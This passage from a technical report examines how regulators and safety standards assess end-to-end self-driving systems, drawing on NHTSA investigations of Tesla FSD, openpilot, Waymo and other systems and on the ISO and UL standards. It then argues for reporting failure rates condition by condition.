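Safety models can hide the same change. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) puts the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours at well below 1% for a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, and at more than 3% in the worst case for a rate of 10⁻⁵. Those rates describe the driving policy and its safety monitor together, so a bad policy with a strong monitor can have the same rate as a good policy with a weak one.

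Developers should record every intervention by the checker, along with the path the policy proposed, and report the intervention rate for each version and slice. The raw count can mislead, because a more sensitive checker intervenes more often even if the policy hasn't changed. To measure the effect of a policy change, developers can run the old and new policies in the same simulated scenarios with the same checker. Repeating the runs with the checker switched off shows which interventions prevented a crash and which were false alarms.

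## What have investigations and approvals of deployed systems shown?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a runtime monitor, called the degradation detection system, that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust makes the camera images too poor to rely on. NHTSA, the US regulator, is investigating whether this monitor works. The agency's public files describe how FSD, a widely sold end-to-end product, has failed on ordinary roads, but they contain little of the information a tester would need to work out how often or why it fails.

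### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

By then the agency had identified nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary stage, reports that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. (The summary leaves it unclear whether the nine include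 these.)

The alleged defect is FSD's failure to warn the driver, so Tesla could in principle fix it by warning drivers earlier and more often, even if FSD kept missing cars in glare. Earlier warnings would also mean more false warnings.

Not all nine crashes are evidence against end-to-end learning. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before version 12 replaced Tesla's hand-written driving rules. Tesla also began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and low sun can blind a camera whatever software processes its images.

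Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An Associated Press report in Newsday puts this more strongly, saying the three crashes would not have happened. NHTSA's summary opening the new stage of the investigation raises concerns about both the original monitor and the updated version. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

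The true count is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit begun in August 2025, NHTSA (2025) found that numerous Tesla crash reports had arrived months late, although most were due within one or five days of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

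### What NHTSA asked for in July

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Many of them are what a tester of any end-to-end policy would want to know:

- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, warn the driver and disengage, and which conditions it can't recognise at all
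- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the monitor's training and test data contain, and how many true alarms, false alarms and misses it produced
- what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more misses
- what Tesla means by "regressions", a term it often uses as a metric in internal documents
- the software version, logs and video for every relevant crash, with a rendering of FSD's planned path and the road users around it

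The last item could help separate missed detections from bad decisions, if the planned path depends on the objects in the rendering. The version numbers would also show which crashes happened under the older, hand-written planner.

NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to react.

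In the letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. It could use those figures to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in poor visibility such as glare. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of poor visibility would be one every 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion miles would be one every 111 million. Tesla could estimate how many miles were driven in poor visibility by checking a random sample of its recordings.

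The letter also asks whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk is accurate. In one, Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". Driving about 206 million miles a day gives Tesla many chances to record rare events, but recording an event is not evidence that the policy can handle it, particularly if a person was driving.

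Tesla's 24 answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on crash records, test results, design changes and "Radar Saves Us". At that point NHTSA had neither closed the case nor announced a defect.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

A second inquiry, PE25012, concerns traffic safety violations that may occur in good visibility while FSD is engaged. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 for an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

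| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or not stopping fully for a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one behaviour, so the rows can overlap. The first row also includes complaints that the car displayed the wrong traffic light colour.

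In at least some of the red-light crashes, FSD appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. Drivers have difficulty supervising this because they have little reason to expect a car that has just stopped correctly to move. The agency is therefore examining whether FSD's manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to intervene.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. If Tesla's fix applies only to Joppa, the same arrangement of lights elsewhere could still cause a crash, so the fix needs testing at other junctions.

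NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in December 2025 and later extended part of the deadline to 13 April (NHTSA, 2026). The number of alleged violations had grown to more than 80 when TechCrunch published *Feds intensify investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software*. Complaints tend to increase after an investigation makes the news, so a rising count doesn't establish that FSD got worse.

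### Stopped vehicles and the Comma inquiry

In September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into almost exactly the stopped-car problem in openpilot, an open-source program that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Openpilot runs on a device that Comma.ai sells and owners fit to their existing cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the agency's file, PE26007, which covers about 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", which could mean either a missed detection or a bad decision.

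One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of the software modified by third parties. Until NHTSA establishes which hardware and software was active in each of the five crashes, nobody can tell whether the fault is in Comma's own release, the modifications or both.

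Comma reports 402 million miles of driving with its system. Three deaths over that distance would be 0.75 per 100 million miles, below the US average of 1.10. But with only two fatal crashes, the true rate could be from about 0.06 to 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the calculation assumes that Comma knows of every crash. Drivers were also supposed to be supervising the system. Even if the overall rate is low, all five crashes are of one kind, which Comma knew about. Comma's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control, according to Infobae.

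Openpilot's network learns a path from driving video, so its steering is close to end-to-end. Openpilot's speed control varies with the car and the settings, and in some cars the manufacturer's cruise control still sets the speed. The failure to brake may therefore be unrelated to the learned path.

Conventional systems have also hit stopped cars. Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free motorway system that uses cameras and radar, was active in two fatal crashes in early 2024. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings. Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people, and neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The board found that the drivers had relied too much on the system. Ford pointed out that the board had found no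 quality defects or equipment failures.

### Safe on average, wrong about school buses

Tesla and Waymo both publish figures for their whole fleets. In late 2025, Tesla's safety page listed about five million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. At that rate, there would be about 200 major collisions in a billion miles, so nine crashes in glare or dust would hardly change the figure. The figure also measures the car and its supervising driver together, and the cars in Tesla's fleet are newer than the average American car.

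Waymo's figures are better evidence because its cars have no driver to correct them and the company compares them with human drivers in the same cities. It reported that in 127 million miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Yet in December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Austin's school district had counted 19 such passes since the start of the school year, some after Waymo updated its software to prevent them.

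Both facts can be true, since none of the 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses injured a child and so none counted as a crash. The average hides this fault because encounters with stopped school buses are a small share of driving, and because the metric counts collisions rather than illegal passes.

In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes, so a collision count would also miss the alleged behaviour. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

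Driverless cars also have trouble at emergency scenes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) summarises a letter that NHTSA sent to developers on 8 July 2026, after cars drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these are rare "edge cases".

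Outsiders often can't assign a crash to a slice because the reports omit details. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped completely in live motorway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the company redacted the narrative, the software version and the field describing where the system was meant to operate. The cars may have stopped because of a false detection, a monitor's fallback or something the driver did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem with redacted records in November. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler system, so a report that doesn't distinguish it from FSD provides no evidence about end-to-end driving.

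The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, objects that the federal crash data don't account for how many vehicles a company has or how far they drive. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by their number of crashes. It matters less for finding faults, because five similar crashes are a reason to look further even if the mileage is unknown.

### What an open investigation establishes

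NHTSA opens an investigation when it considers a fault plausible enough to examine. Some investigations end without further action, while others lead to repairs. In January 2025, the agency began investigating low-speed crashes by Teslas that owners were summoning across car parks by phone. It closed the case in April 2026, which *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) attributes to the small number of incidents and their low severity. NHTSA also investigated Avride after 16 crashes in Texas involving its automated cars, which were driving with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that Avride recalled 223 vehicles three months after the investigation began because their software could change lanes without yielding.

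Even confirming a defect would not show that end-to-end learning caused it. The systems differ in architecture and in how much they leave to the driver. On the usual scale, from the engineering society SAE, a Level 2 system needs a driver to supervise at all times, while a Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain.

| System | Level | Architecture | Fault in question |
|---|---|---|---|
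| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | 2 | End-to-end policy since version 12, cameras only | Late warnings in poor visibility; red lights; wrong lanes |
| Comma's openpilot | 2 | Learned path; speed control varies | Stopped and slow vehicles |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Conventional driver assistance, cameras and radar | Stationary vehicles |
| Waymo | 4 | Trained end to end, with readable outputs | Stopped school buses |

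Trouble with stationary vehicles occurs in two quite different designs. Conventional cruise control has long had this problem, partly because its software ignores many stationary radar echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges. We can't tell from these files whether the architecture is to blame, because they contain no crash rates involving stationary vehicles for cars that are similar apart from their architecture.

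The NTSB (2026) found that US rules don't require partly automated cars to record the necessary data, so the records may not exist. It also found that manufacturers are not sufficiently aware of crashes involving their own systems.

### Approval before sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually investigates afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day. The audit is examining, in part, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car.

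Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, not driving decisions. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first US performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA also rates driver assistance, and Tesla's 2026 Model Y passed eight of its tests, but these cover standard features such as automatic emergency braking and don't assess FSD (The Next Web, 2026).

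Europe requires approval before sale. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. According to Popa, an EU-wide vote was due in October, and the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request to protect commercial secrets. Other researchers therefore can't check how thoroughly the authority tested FSD in low sun and dust, or reuse the results.

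The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted new rules on 24 June 2026 for cars that drive themselves. The manufacturer must present a safety case and have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and responding to incidents. Testing takes place in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. The rules don't cover FSD (Supervised), because its driver is still responsible.

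None of this depends on the system having separate modules, although the safety case for a monolithic policy can't include separate detection rates.

### Standards and a system with one part

Safety cases usually draw on industry standards. ISO 26262, the oldest of the main ones, fits end-to-end policies worst. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines an integrity level from A to D (the strictest). Engineers then divide the safety requirements among the hardware and software parts and test each part against the requirements assigned to it.

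A monolithic policy has almost no separable parts, so the whole network must meet the strictest safety requirement that applies to any of its functions. But ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between sufficiently independent elements, which is one argument for running a classical checker beside the policy. The standard's usual measures of software testing don't help much either, because they count how much of the code the tests have executed. Many networks perform the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph can execute nearly all of the code.

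A policy may drive into a stopped car in glare even though every chip and line of code is working as designed, much as Ford said of BlueCruise. ISO 21448 addresses such cases. It covers "functional insufficiencies", the term NHTSA used about emergency scenes, and the triggering conditions that expose them, such as low sun. Developers have to test known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can do this with tests of the whole car, but triggering conditions are harder to guess when nobody can say which part would fail.

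ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. Developers have to specify what their data must contain, look for gaps in it and argue that the learned component meets its safety requirements. That component might be a pedestrian detector with a stated miss rate in a modular car, but in an end-to-end car it is nearly the whole driving system. The safety requirement is then close to "drive safely", which someone still has to break down into things a tester can measure.

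UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision, so it fits Waymo better than FSD (Supervised). Philip Koopman, whose two imaginary cars appeared earlier, led the work on it. The standard does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Developers must support each claim in the safety case with evidence, go through long lists of hazards and justify leaving any out. They must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show if a claim is false. For the claim that a car waits for school buses, the indicator could be the share of stopped buses it passes. The first few passes in Austin would then have contradicted the safety case, even if no one was injured.

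None of the four standards sets an acceptable crash rate for a driving policy. The numerical targets in ISO 26262, such as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D, apply to random hardware faults.

### Which provisions would catch a fault in low sun?

An approval test would probably miss the fault in version 2 from the earlier example, which fails once every 200 km in low sun but has a better overall record than its predecessor. If the authority drives toward a low sun 20 times, for 500 metres each time, it covers 10 km and has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. Placing a stopped car in the lane each time would improve the odds, but the authority would only think to do this if it already suspected a problem with that combination.

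The safety case is a better place to look if the authority asks for results by condition. The authority should require the failure rate in low sun, the distance driven to measure it, and a comparison with the previous version. ISO 21448 supports this request because low sun is a well-known triggering condition. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the authority can also ask how many low-sun examples the training and test data contain. NHTSA asked Tesla much the same questions in July 2026, after nine crashes. The safety management system can help with updates if its procedures block a release that performs worse in any one condition. An audit that checks only whether such a procedure exists would not reveal the fault.

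In-service reporting has far more data. If a million cars each drive 40 km a day, version 1 fails four times a day in low sun and version 2 fails about 200 times. Total failures drop from about 800 a day to 600, so a report that gives only totals would show an improvement. The manufacturer therefore has to report the failures and the distance driven in each condition.

Recordings made in low sun are easy to label, because software can calculate the sun's position from the time, the place and the car's heading. Fog and dust are harder. If the label comes from the car's own monitor and the monitor fails to detect fog, a crash in that fog is recorded as a crash in clear weather. Manufacturers would need a separate source for these labels, such as weather stations or people reviewing the video, at least for every crash and for a random sample of ordinary drives.
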